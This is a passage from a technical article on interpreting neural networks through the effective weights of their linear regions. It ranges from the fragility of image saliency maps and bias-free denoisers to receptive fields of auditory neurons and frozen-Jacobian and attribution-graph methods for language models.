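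The distance to the nearest wall is a worst case. In an image of 784 pixels, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given uᵢ, so reaching that unit's wall typically takes a step about 28 times (the square root of 784) as long as the direct one.

### How large the regions are

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 points to the nearest wall in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of hidden units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is roughly 0.002 to 0.008. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by two of its 255 grey levels moves the input by about 0.008.

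These are averages, and the individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. The results were similar for random points, training images and test images. The average distance rose early in training and then fell back to about where it started. A straight line through an image crossed about one region per hidden unit in the untrained networks, and training did not change this by much. Small regions therefore don't show that a network has learned something intricate.

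The walls should be further away for a unit in a low layer, since fewer units can change its map. If the same rule held for the first layer alone, the typical distance to a wall would be about three times as large for a second-layer unit in this network. Hanin and Rolnick did not measure this.

A region can extend a long way in some directions even though its nearest wall is very close to the image. Zhang and Wu searched the region of each test image for the point that their network would most confidently assign to each of the ten digits. The furthest of these ten points was on average 26.35 from the image for an ordinary network trained at a learning rate of 0.001. Pixels ran from −1 to 1, so an all-black image and an all-white one are 56 apart. Batch normalisation reduced the average to 14.90, while dropout hardly changed it (25.28). At a learning rate of 0.0001, the averages were 23.81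 for the ordinary network and 7.61 with batch normalisation. Two networks of nearly equal accuracy can therefore have regions of very different sizes.

At the lower learning rate, the region of a test image in the ordinary network contained points from an average of 8.8 of the ten classes. Zhang and Wu think this contradicts Hanin and Rolnick, who expected two inputs in the same region to be unlikely to get different labels. But Hanin and Rolnick were discussing inputs closer together than the typical distance to a wall, whereas Zhang and Wu searched the whole region, so both could be right.

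The number of walls near the data may also depend on how long training continues. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define a network's local complexity as the density of walls around its data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. A unit adds most to this density when its pre-activation is close to zero and its effective weight vector is long, which also means its wall is close. They prove that local complexity limits how much the network's output can vary over the data.

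They built this theory to explain why, as Humayun and colleagues found, the number of regions near the data drops sharply very late in training while the network becomes more resistant to adversarial changes (small changes designed to alter its answer). Hanin and Rolnick trained for only 20 epochs, which may have been too few for such a drop. Measuring the distances in the network being studied is safer than taking them from either paper.

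### Just past the wall

Crossing a wall changes the weights at once, but the error in the predicted value grows gradually from zero, because a unit that has just switched has a pre-activation close to zero. At (3, 0.5), half a unit past the wall of h₃, the map from (3, 2) gives 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, and the true value is 3. At (3, 0.9), it gives 3.1, which is 0.1 too high.

When a first-layer unit switches on or off, the effective weights of a second-layer unit change by the first-layer unit's filter times the weight connecting the two. If hundreds of other units stay on, the image of those weights may barely change. Zhang and Wu checked how similar the maps of nearby regions are by following 100 random directions from each of 1,000 test images, up to a distance of 0.2. In each new region they computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores. These gradients usually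 pointed in much the same direction as the one at the original image, though batch normalisation made them slightly less alike. Zhang and Wu add that the similarity declines rapidly as networks get deeper, so their three-layer result may not hold for large image classifiers.

A map can therefore be useful well outside its region, but this is not guaranteed, so one has to compare its output with forward passes.

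### Training a network to have larger regions

Another approach is to train the network so that its walls are further from the data. Lee and colleagues (2019) start with a term in the training objective that rewards a large distance between each training input and its nearest wall. This term is hard to optimise because it depends on a single unit at a time and divides by the length of a gradient, so they replace it with a smoother one, modelled on support vector machines, that treats the size of the pre-activations and the length of the gradients separately. For large images, they estimate the smoother term from a random subset of the inputs they would otherwise need, which lets them train residual networks on colour images of 299 by 299 pixels.

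In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), Croce and colleagues instead aim to guarantee that no small change to an image alters its label. They find the regions of normally trained networks too small for any meaningful guarantee. Their method pushes both the region walls and the boundary between classes away from each training point. On some datasets, they could then calculate the smallest label-changing perturbation exactly for up to 99% of the test points.

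The two aims differ because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a gradient can be both stable and large, in which case the output changes quickly but predictably. Stability is more useful for visualisation. However, either kind of training produces a new network, and pictures of that network do not explain the original one.

### Why the map can change while the output barely moves

In the worked network, the inputs (0.01, 2) and (−0.01, 2) have the same pre-activation, −0.99, but their effective weights are (1, −1) and (−1, −1), so the weight of x₁ changes sign. The output of a piecewise-linear network is continuous, but its gradient jumps at the walls between linear regions. In a large network, a tiny change to an image can cross many walls, and someone can choose the change so that the jumps add up.

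Ghorbani and colleagues did this for class scores in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They made imperceptible changes to images that left the predicted label the same but moved the highlighted areas to parts a person would not consider important. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces an example for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In its geometric account, an adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, whereas an attack on the explanation moves it along the boundary to a place where the boundary faces another way. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the explanation fastest was nearly at right angles to the one that changes the score fastest.

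Dombrowski and colleagues went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) by choosing a target for the altered map. They gradually adjusted the pixels to reduce the sum of two penalties, one for the map's difference from the target and one for any change in the network's output. Inside a linear region the gradient is constant, so small pixel changes leave it the same and can't guide the search. During the search they therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), and then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

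Both results undermine a common way of reading these maps, in which one picture is taken to show how the network treats all images that look the same. However, both attacks search for the worst case, and ordinary neighbouring images may have much more similar maps. Neither result shows that the gradient is wrong, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that fragile maps do not mean the methods are broken.

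### Measuring changes that the output does not show

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta measures how much of the change in a map is visible in the network's output. The measurement uses a knowledge matrix with a row for each class, a column for each pixel value and a final column for the effective bias. The pixel columns hold gradient times input, so each row, including the bias, adds up to its class score. For an ImageNet classifier, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns.

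When an image changes and a row of the matrix changes with it, the visible part of the row's change is the change in its sum, divided equally among the columns. The rest sums to zero and doesn't affect the score. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole change. Armenta defines coherence as the squared change in the scores divided by the squared change in the matrix. It is 1 when a single pixel changes and no unit switches.

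A single hidden unit has a one-row matrix. In the worked network, that row is (3, −2, 1) at the input (3, 2). The results at other inputs are below.

| New input | New row | Change in the row | Change in z | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (4, −2, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | (4, −3, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
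| (−3, 2) | (3, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | undefined |

In the second line, the visible part is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the invisible part is (−⅓, 1⅔, −1⅓).

Armenta applied six adversarial attacks to three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). The median coherence was at most 0.23 for every combination of attack and network, so most of the change in the matrix did not show in the scores. With one attack, the median was higher for two older networks, at 1.72 for AlexNet and 1.25 for VGG. Coherence was lowest for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes and highest for those that continue after that, which mostly reflects how far each attack moves the scores.

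The last two lines of the table show that the invisible part does not always reflect a real change in the network's local linear map, which is how Armenta interprets it. The inputs (3, 2) and (4, 3) lie in the same region and have the same map, but the coherence is zero because the two contributions change by opposite amounts. Between (3, 2) and (−3, 2), the weight of x₁ changes sign, but the row stays the same because x₁ changes sign too. Comparing u and c directly shows whether a unit's map has changed.

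Armenta also proves that crossing a wall adds only an invisible change to the matrix, and conjectures that attacks which cross more walls have lower coherence. In a small test on VGG, images in which more units had switched tended to have lower coherence, after allowing for the change in the scores (correlations between −0.30 and −0.34).

Two attempts to use the matrices failed. The first was to detect adversarial images. Armenta took an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 and gave six standard detectors either its knowledge matrices or the activations of its last hidden layer. Five detectors did better with the activations, and the sixth was close to guessing with both. When each representation was paired with its best detector, the activations did better than the matrices on all 16 attacks.

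The second was to calculate, from the map at an image, the smallest change that would make the network assign the image to another class. Armenta tried this 54 times on the three ImageNet networks. The linear map predicted a new label every time, but every change moved the image out of the linear region, and the network's label never switched. The changes were large, with some pixels pushed to the limit of their range.

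### What keeps the other units off

At (2, 0) in the worked network, the effective weights are (1, 0), but x₂ still matters because its low value keeps h₃ off. If x₂ rises above 1, h₃ turns on and starts to lower z. The picture does not show this because it includes only the units that are on.

Szymanski and colleagues propose a second picture for the units that are off, which they call inactive state sensitivity, or Insens. For each such unit i, they compute

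ωᵢ = (zᵢ / (uᵢ·uᵢ)) uᵢ.

Since zᵢ is negative, this vector points away from the unit's wall, further into the region where the unit is off. Its length is |zᵢ|/‖uᵢ‖, the distance to the wall. They multiply each vector by the fraction of training inputs that turn its unit on, so a unit that is never on contributes nothing, and then add up the results across the layer.

At (2, 0), h₂ gives (2, 0) and h₃ gives (0, −1). If each unit is on for half of the training inputs, the Insens picture is (1, −0.5). The picture now includes x₂, and raising x₁ or lowering x₂ would keep the present pattern.

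The units furthest from their walls contribute the most to this sum, but the units closest to switching are the most likely to change the map. Opposite vectors can also cancel in the sum. A list of the nearest walls, with a picture of each, would be more informative for predicting when a map will fail.

For MNIST digits, the Insens picture of the last hidden layer emphasised the contrast between the strokes and the dark pixels immediately around them. Szymanski and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to 10,000 test images. The network classified the clean versions with over 99% accuracy.

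| Where the noise was | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Background, except for a 3-pixel outline around the digit | 87% |
| Entire background | 32% |
| Background, except for as many pixels around the edge of the image | 45% |

The last condition is a good control, because it leaves the same number of clean pixels in a different place. The network clearly relies on the dark outline. The test is weaker evidence for Insens itself, since even someone who hadn't looked at any picture might expect noise right next to the strokes to do the most harm. A stronger test would use a case where Insens and the ordinary gradient lead to different predictions.

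### A checklist

Before interpreting a picture of a unit's effective weights, one should do the following:

1. **Reproduce the value.** Check u·x + c against the forward pass, taking c from the biases.
2. **Measure the distance to the nearest wall.** Take the smallest |zᵢ|/‖uᵢ‖ over the units in the layers below, and compare it with the size of the changes the interpretation is about.
3. **Perturb the input.** Make the edits that matter to the interpretation and compare the change the map predicts with a forward pass. If no lower unit has switched, the two must agree up to rounding error, and any larger difference is a mistake in the calculation. If some have switched, the difference shows how well the map holds outside its region.
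4. **Compare neighbouring inputs.** Compute the maps for slightly noisy copies of the image and for the most similar images in the dataset. A feature that appears in only one of these maps belongs to that region and not to the unit in general.
5. **Compare an untrained network.** Repeat the steps with random weights, as in the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Only patterns that do not appear there can be evidence of what the unit has learned.

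## Applying the method to denoisers, sensory neurons and language models

Nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit's map in an image classifier should look like, so checking one takes many indirect comparisons. Maps in denoisers, networks that remove noise from images, are easier to check. Each output pixel is a unit with its own linear map, and for some simple kinds of image mathematicians know the best map.

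### One filter per output pixel

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained networks to remove random noise added to every pixel of a photograph. Within a linear region, a rectifier network turns the noisy image y into Ay + b, where A is the Jacobian. Row i of A holds the effective weights of output pixel i, and entry i of b is its effective bias.

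They first looked at b, which was small at noise levels within the training range, where most of the output came from the weights. At stronger noise, b grew very rapidly and the denoising failed. They therefore removed every additive constant from the network, including those in batch normalisation. The bias-free networks did as well as the originals within the training range and kept working far beyond it. One of them, trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), still matched the best methods of the time at 90. The change worked in all four architectures they tried, though they say their results do not fully explain why. It did not make the networks generalise to unfamiliar amounts of blur.

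Removing the biases also makes the maps simpler. In the worked network, doubling the input (3, 2) to (6, 4) raises z from 2 to 3 rather than 4, because h₃ has a bias of −1. Without that bias, z would double from 1 to 2. In a bias-free rectifier network, an image and all its brighter and dimmer copies have the same units on, so they share one map. The effective bias is always zero, so gradient times input sums exactly to the output.

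Each row of A, drawn as an image, acted as a filter that took a weighted average of the pixels around the output pixel. The weights added up to one, although some were negative. Nothing in the architecture forces this, so the networks must have learned it. In a smooth part of the photograph the filter spread out in all directions, and near an edge it stayed on the output pixel's side of the edge, which avoids blurring it. With stronger noise the filters covered a larger area. The Wiener filter, a classical method from 1950, also averages over a larger area when there is more noise, but it uses the same filter everywhere in the image.

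Mohan and colleagues also studied the whole matrix A for ten photographs. Most of its singular values were close to zero, and the input and output directions for the larger ones were nearly the same. The network therefore kept the part of the noisy image that lay in a small set of directions and discarded the rest. The clean photograph lay almost entirely within the directions it kept.

The number of directions the denoiser kept, d, measured as the sum of the squared singular values, fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A denoiser that always kept the same d directions would let through noise with a total variance of dσ², so doubling σ would quadruple the squared error. If d halves at the same time, the squared error only doubles, which matches the performance Mohan and colleagues measured. Few of the pictures discussed so far have led to such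 a quantitative prediction. They nevertheless call their interpretations "very local", because small changes to the image switch units on or off and so change A.

### Comparing the maps with the best possible ones

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, compared such maps with theory. Diffusion models generate images by applying a denoiser over and over, starting from pure noise. For the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error, the Jacobian is

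Cov(x | y)/σ²,

the covariance of the clean image x given the noisy image y, divided by the variance of the noise. So the best filter for pixel i gives weight to pixel j to the extent that the two clean values still vary together once the noisy image is known.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same clean brightness, and we know nothing else about that brightness. The best estimate for each is the average of the two noisy values, so both filters are (0.5, 0.5). If instead an edge separates the pixels and their values are unrelated, the filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The filters that Mohan and colleagues found around edges behave in the same way.

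A covariance matrix is symmetric, and the Jacobians of trained denoisers nearly are. One can then write the output of a bias-free denoiser as

f(y) = λ₁(y·e₁)e₁ + λ₂(y·e₂)e₂ + …,

where each eigenvector e_k is a pattern with as many pixels as the image, and λ_k is the fraction of that pattern the denoiser keeps. For a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. The finer the waves, the less of them the network kept. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

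To find out whether the waves came from the faces or from the network, they trained another denoiser on images of a single disc. These images vary in only five ways: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. When there is little noise, the best denoiser should therefore keep five patterns and discard the rest. The trained network's first five patterns closely matched the correct ones, but it also kept waves along the edge of the disc and across the background. It kept more patterns as the noise decreased, and it performed worse than the best possible denoiser.

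The network is thus biased toward waves in a way that the data do not justify. This matters when interpreting a unit's map, because a pattern can affect a trained network's output without being a useful response to anything in the training images. Comparison with an untrained network might not reveal this, because the pattern could appear only after training, but using a dataset with a known best answer does reveal it.

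For images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, harmonic patterns are close to the best choice, and networks trained on such images performed near the theoretical optimum. Networks trained on faces with the same pixel scrambling applied to every image did much worse than those trained on ordinary faces. Both results suggest that the bias toward harmonic patterns comes from convolution. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this explanation with further evidence of harmonic patterns in convolutional denoisers but not in transformer ones.

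Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 faces and used them to generate images from the same starting noise. The two denoisers produced nearly identical images, which did not resemble faces in either training set. The function the networks learned therefore depends little on which faces they were trained on. Their linear maps are probably similar too, although two functions with nearly equal outputs can have different gradients.

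Bias-free networks are still used. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free rule throughout ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Most of the denoisers in its comparison either need an estimate of the noise level or are 15 to 39 times as large.

### Receptive fields that change with the sound

In neuroscience, a receptive field describes which stimuli affect a neuron. To estimate one for hearing, researchers usually fit a linear model that predicts the neuron's response from the loudness of each frequency over the last fraction of a second. The weights form an image, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The model is easy to interpret but predicts poorly where the brain's response is far from linear.

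Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, replaced the linear model with a convolutional rectifier network and computed its linear map at each moment. They recorded from electrodes in the brains of five epilepsy patients who were listening to 30 minutes of stories. Of the 97 sites that responded to speech, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which handles later stages of processing. They trained a separate network for each of these sites to predict its response from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound.

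The network predicted the response better than the linear model did at 87 of the 97 sites. On average, it explained 10 percentage points more of the variance, after a correction for noise in the recordings. The gain was 7 points in Heschl's gyrus and 13 in the superior temporal gyrus, where one would expect responses to be less linear.

Keshishian and colleagues computed the receptive field at each moment with the rectifier formula for effective weights. The result has the same axes as the usual linear receptive field, so neuroscientists already know how to read it. It also changes as the speech continues. They noticed three kinds of change:

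- **Gain change.** The pattern stays the same but becomes stronger or weaker. This may reflect the way neurons adapt to recent sounds.
- **Temporal hold.** The pattern moves back in time from one moment to the next, so the site keeps responding to the same brief sound as that sound recedes into the past. A fixed linear filter can produce a long response only by blurring the timing of the sound.
- **Shape change.** The site becomes sensitive to a different combination of frequencies and times.

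Temporal hold and shape change were significantly greater in the superior temporal gyrus, while gain change was about the same in both areas. Together, the three measures predicted how much better the network did than the linear model (with a correlation of 0.76 across sites). This is useful evidence that the changes in the maps matter, because it relates them to prediction accuracy.

The study also avoids some weaknesses of the faces experiment. Keshishian and colleagues removed the shifts in time from each site's maps, then grouped the maps with k-means. They compared maps by correlation, so that differences in strength would not count, and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. Sites had between one and six clusters, and 84.9% had only one. Montúfar and colleagues could not have obtained this result because they used four clusters for every unit. A site with one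 cluster may still have many maps, however, because maps that vary continuously do not form separate groups.

To find out which parts of a map were reliable, the researchers trained 20 networks for each site, leaving out a different twentieth of the training data each time. They averaged the 20 maps and set a weight to zero unless at least 19 of the networks agreed on its sign. This removes weights that arise by chance in training, which no check on a single network would catch. But the averaged map, like the centre of a cluster, is not the exact map of any network.

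Even an exact map describes the network, not the brain. Two networks could predict a site's responses equally well and still have different gradients, especially for sounds unlike those in the recordings. The agreement among the 20 networks makes this less worrying for ordinary speech. Each electrode also picks up the activity of many neurons, so a change in the map's shape might mean that different neurons are responding.

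Later studies have applied the method to single neurons. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports that a deep network explained more variance than the linear model for most of the neurons studied, and describes the neurons using the same three kinds of change. In *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) fitted a network to neurons in ferret auditory cortex and used the network's changing receptive fields to find the sound patterns to which the neurons are tuned.

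### Why language models need a different approach

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain three operations that are not piecewise linear.

The first is the activation function. Many models use Swish, defined as z times sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Swish resembles a rectifier with a rounded corner. Its slope changes everywhere, so it is not exactly linear in any region around an input.

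Normalisation also causes trouble. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, which depends on the current input.

The third operation, attention, carries information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far, using weights that it also computes from the tokens. The output is therefore a product of weights and values that both vary with the input.

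One can still write each operation as its input multiplied by a factor that depends on that input. Freezing means calculating the factor at the current input and then treating it as a constant. For Swish, the factor is the sigmoid of the input z. At z = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so multiplying z by the frozen factor gives 0.731, which is the output of Swish. The derivative of Swish there is 0.928, so multiplying z by the derivative gives the wrong output.

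Freezing the factor and differentiating give the same result for a rectifier, because the factor equals the slope. They can differ for Swish and hard tanh. Freezing uses the factor rather than the slope so that the linear map reproduces the output without a constant term.

With an added constant, the derivative can also reproduce the output. The tangent to Swish at z = 1 is the line 0.928z − 0.197. The next table compares this tangent with the frozen map as z changes.

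| z | Swish | Frozen map, 0.731z | Tangent, 0.928z − 0.197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |

The frozen map is correct at 0, where Swish is also zero, but the tangent is much better for small changes around z = 1. The frozen map can also get the direction of change wrong. At z = −2, the frozen factor is 0.119, so the frozen map increases with z, but the true slope of Swish is −0.091.

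### Golden's maps of whole language models

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden froze all three operations at once by holding constant the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. An ordinary backward pass then gives one matrix for each input token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output embedding, from which the model predicts the next token. Freezing affects only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same.

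The method worked for six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision and 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision. In a revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³ at 64-bit precision, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The method needs no extra training, but the models' linear layers must have no biases. For an eight-token input, computing the full set of matrices for Llama 3.2 3B takes about 10 seconds.

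Each row of these matrices corresponds to the effective weights of one unit in the final layer. The row cannot be drawn as a picture because an embedding has no grid of pixels, so Golden looked for the tokens whose embeddings were closest in direction to the row.

For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". Golden took the final-layer units with the longest rows and found that the tokens nearest to those rows included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", all from the prompt. Each column of the matrices gives the effect of one input number on the output, and the tokens nearest to the columns included "most" and "first", both plausible continuations.

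These readings make sense, but they do not yet show that a unit has a particular function. The calculation starts from a prompt about a bridge in Marin, and Golden selected the rows with the largest weights. It would help to compare these rows with the same units' rows for unrelated prompts. If a unit's nearest tokens always come from the current prompt, they reflect the prompt more than the unit.

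The matrices also have very low rank, in the sense that a few input directions account for most of the output. Golden measured this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates, but others can still contribute. For example, the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 1.03. Golden also translated the strongest directions back into tokens. In the later layers these included words about bridges, roads and the San Francisco area, but in the early layers they were unintelligible.

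### What freezing gives up

A rectifier unit's map is exact throughout a linear region, while a frozen map is guaranteed to reproduce the output only at the input where it was computed. The first version of Golden's paper calls the models "locally linear", and the revised version uses the more accurate term "pointwise" linear.

Unlike the map of a linear region, a frozen map does not show which nearby inputs give a unit the same output. For example, RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, to give about (0.85, 1.13). The frozen map for the first output has weights (0.28, 0), as if the second input had no effect. But raising the second input from 4 to 5 also raises the root mean square, and the first output falls from 0.85 to 0.73.

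The very small errors do not show whether a map is informative, because many matrices turn a given input into the same output, and freezing a different factor gives a different matrix. In Llama 3, each activation function receives two numbers, z and w, and returns Swish(z) times w. Golden freezes Swish(z). One could equally well freeze w and the sigmoid factor of Swish(z), and leave z variable. The results for z = 1 and w = 2 are as follows.

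| Method | Weight of z | Weight of w | Weights times inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(z) | 0 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Freeze w and the sigmoid | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |
| True gradient | 1.855 | 0.731 | 3.317 |

Both frozen maps reproduce the output, 1.462, but they differ completely in which number matters. The true gradient gives the effect of a small change in either number, but reproduces the output only with a constant of −1.855. Golden compares the detached Jacobian with the ordinary one and reports that the ordinary one fails to reproduce the output. But that comparison leaves out the constant, and even an exact map of a rectifier network usually fails to reproduce the output without it.

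A language model's linear map for one sentence may predict its output poorly when a word changes. Replacing "bridge" with "road", for example, can change every attention weight and every frozen factor. Golden argues that nearby inputs matter less for a language model because a token can't be changed slightly. That is true of the text, but the numbers inside the model vary continuously from one sentence to another, and a reader of the map usually wants to know what would happen with different words.

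Golden tried using a map with an input other than the one it was computed for. Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed it into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. The result shows that they carry something the later layers can use, but Golden presents only three such examples, as pilot results, and does not compare them with simpler ways of adding the same concept.

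### Measuring the true Jacobian

Freezing could in principle cause the low rank. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B without freezing anything. They used 1,000 text samples and multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small change through the model.

They measured the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions a change can pass through. For Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together, out of 4,096 possible directions. For Gemma it was 5.9. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Golden's, because effective rank and stable rank are different measures, but both studies find that very few directions matter. Freezing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

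They also compared the trained network with an untrained one, a comparison missing from Golden's papers. The effective rank for all of OLMo's layers together fell from about 326 at the start of training to about 42 by the end of pretraining, so training caused most of the narrowing. The exact Jacobian still describes only small changes, but it describes them correctly, which the frozen map does not.

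### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace the hard-to-read part of each layer before they apply freezing. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, which contain its ordinary hidden units. The transcoder's own units, called features, are rarely active, and many respond to something a person can name.

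Freezing the attention weights and the normalisation layers' denominators at their values for a given prompt makes the pre-activation of each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features and input tokens. Each earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by its effective weight on the later feature, which is the same kind of quantity as the contributions of h₁, h₂ and h₃ in the worked network. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows between them.

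In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for producing their first letters, and these features activate another for producing "DAG". The graph keeps these steps separate, much as the pathwise method does for rectifier networks, whereas a single matrix from the input to the output would combine them.

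With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear parts left are the features' activation functions, which pass on values above a threshold and otherwise output zero. The frozen model is therefore piecewise linear again, and a feature's map stays the same within any region of inputs where no earlier feature crosses its threshold. But these regions are defined for the frozen model, and they stop applying to the real model as soon as a change to the prompt alters its attention weights.

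The substitute is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward blocks. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make every output match the original's. As with Golden's maps, this match is exact by construction, so it does not show that the two models work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

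They therefore test the graphs by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. This is the best check available for a frozen map, because it tests the predictions on something other than the input used to construct the map. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers compute the graphs and make the same interventions on any model for which someone has trained transcoders.

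Freezing the attention weights also removes some influences from the graph. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has hardly any effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The graph shows what information moves from one token to another, but not why it moves.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by explaining the attention weights that both Golden and Ameisen and colleagues hold constant. Its method, ACC++, finds the signals that cause an attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention weights) to attend from one token to another. Each signal lies in a small number of directions in the model's activations. ACC++ needs only a single forward pass and no transcoder, so it avoids the errors that come from copying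 the model imperfectly. It could be used to test directly whether "National" affects the acronym by changing where the model attends.
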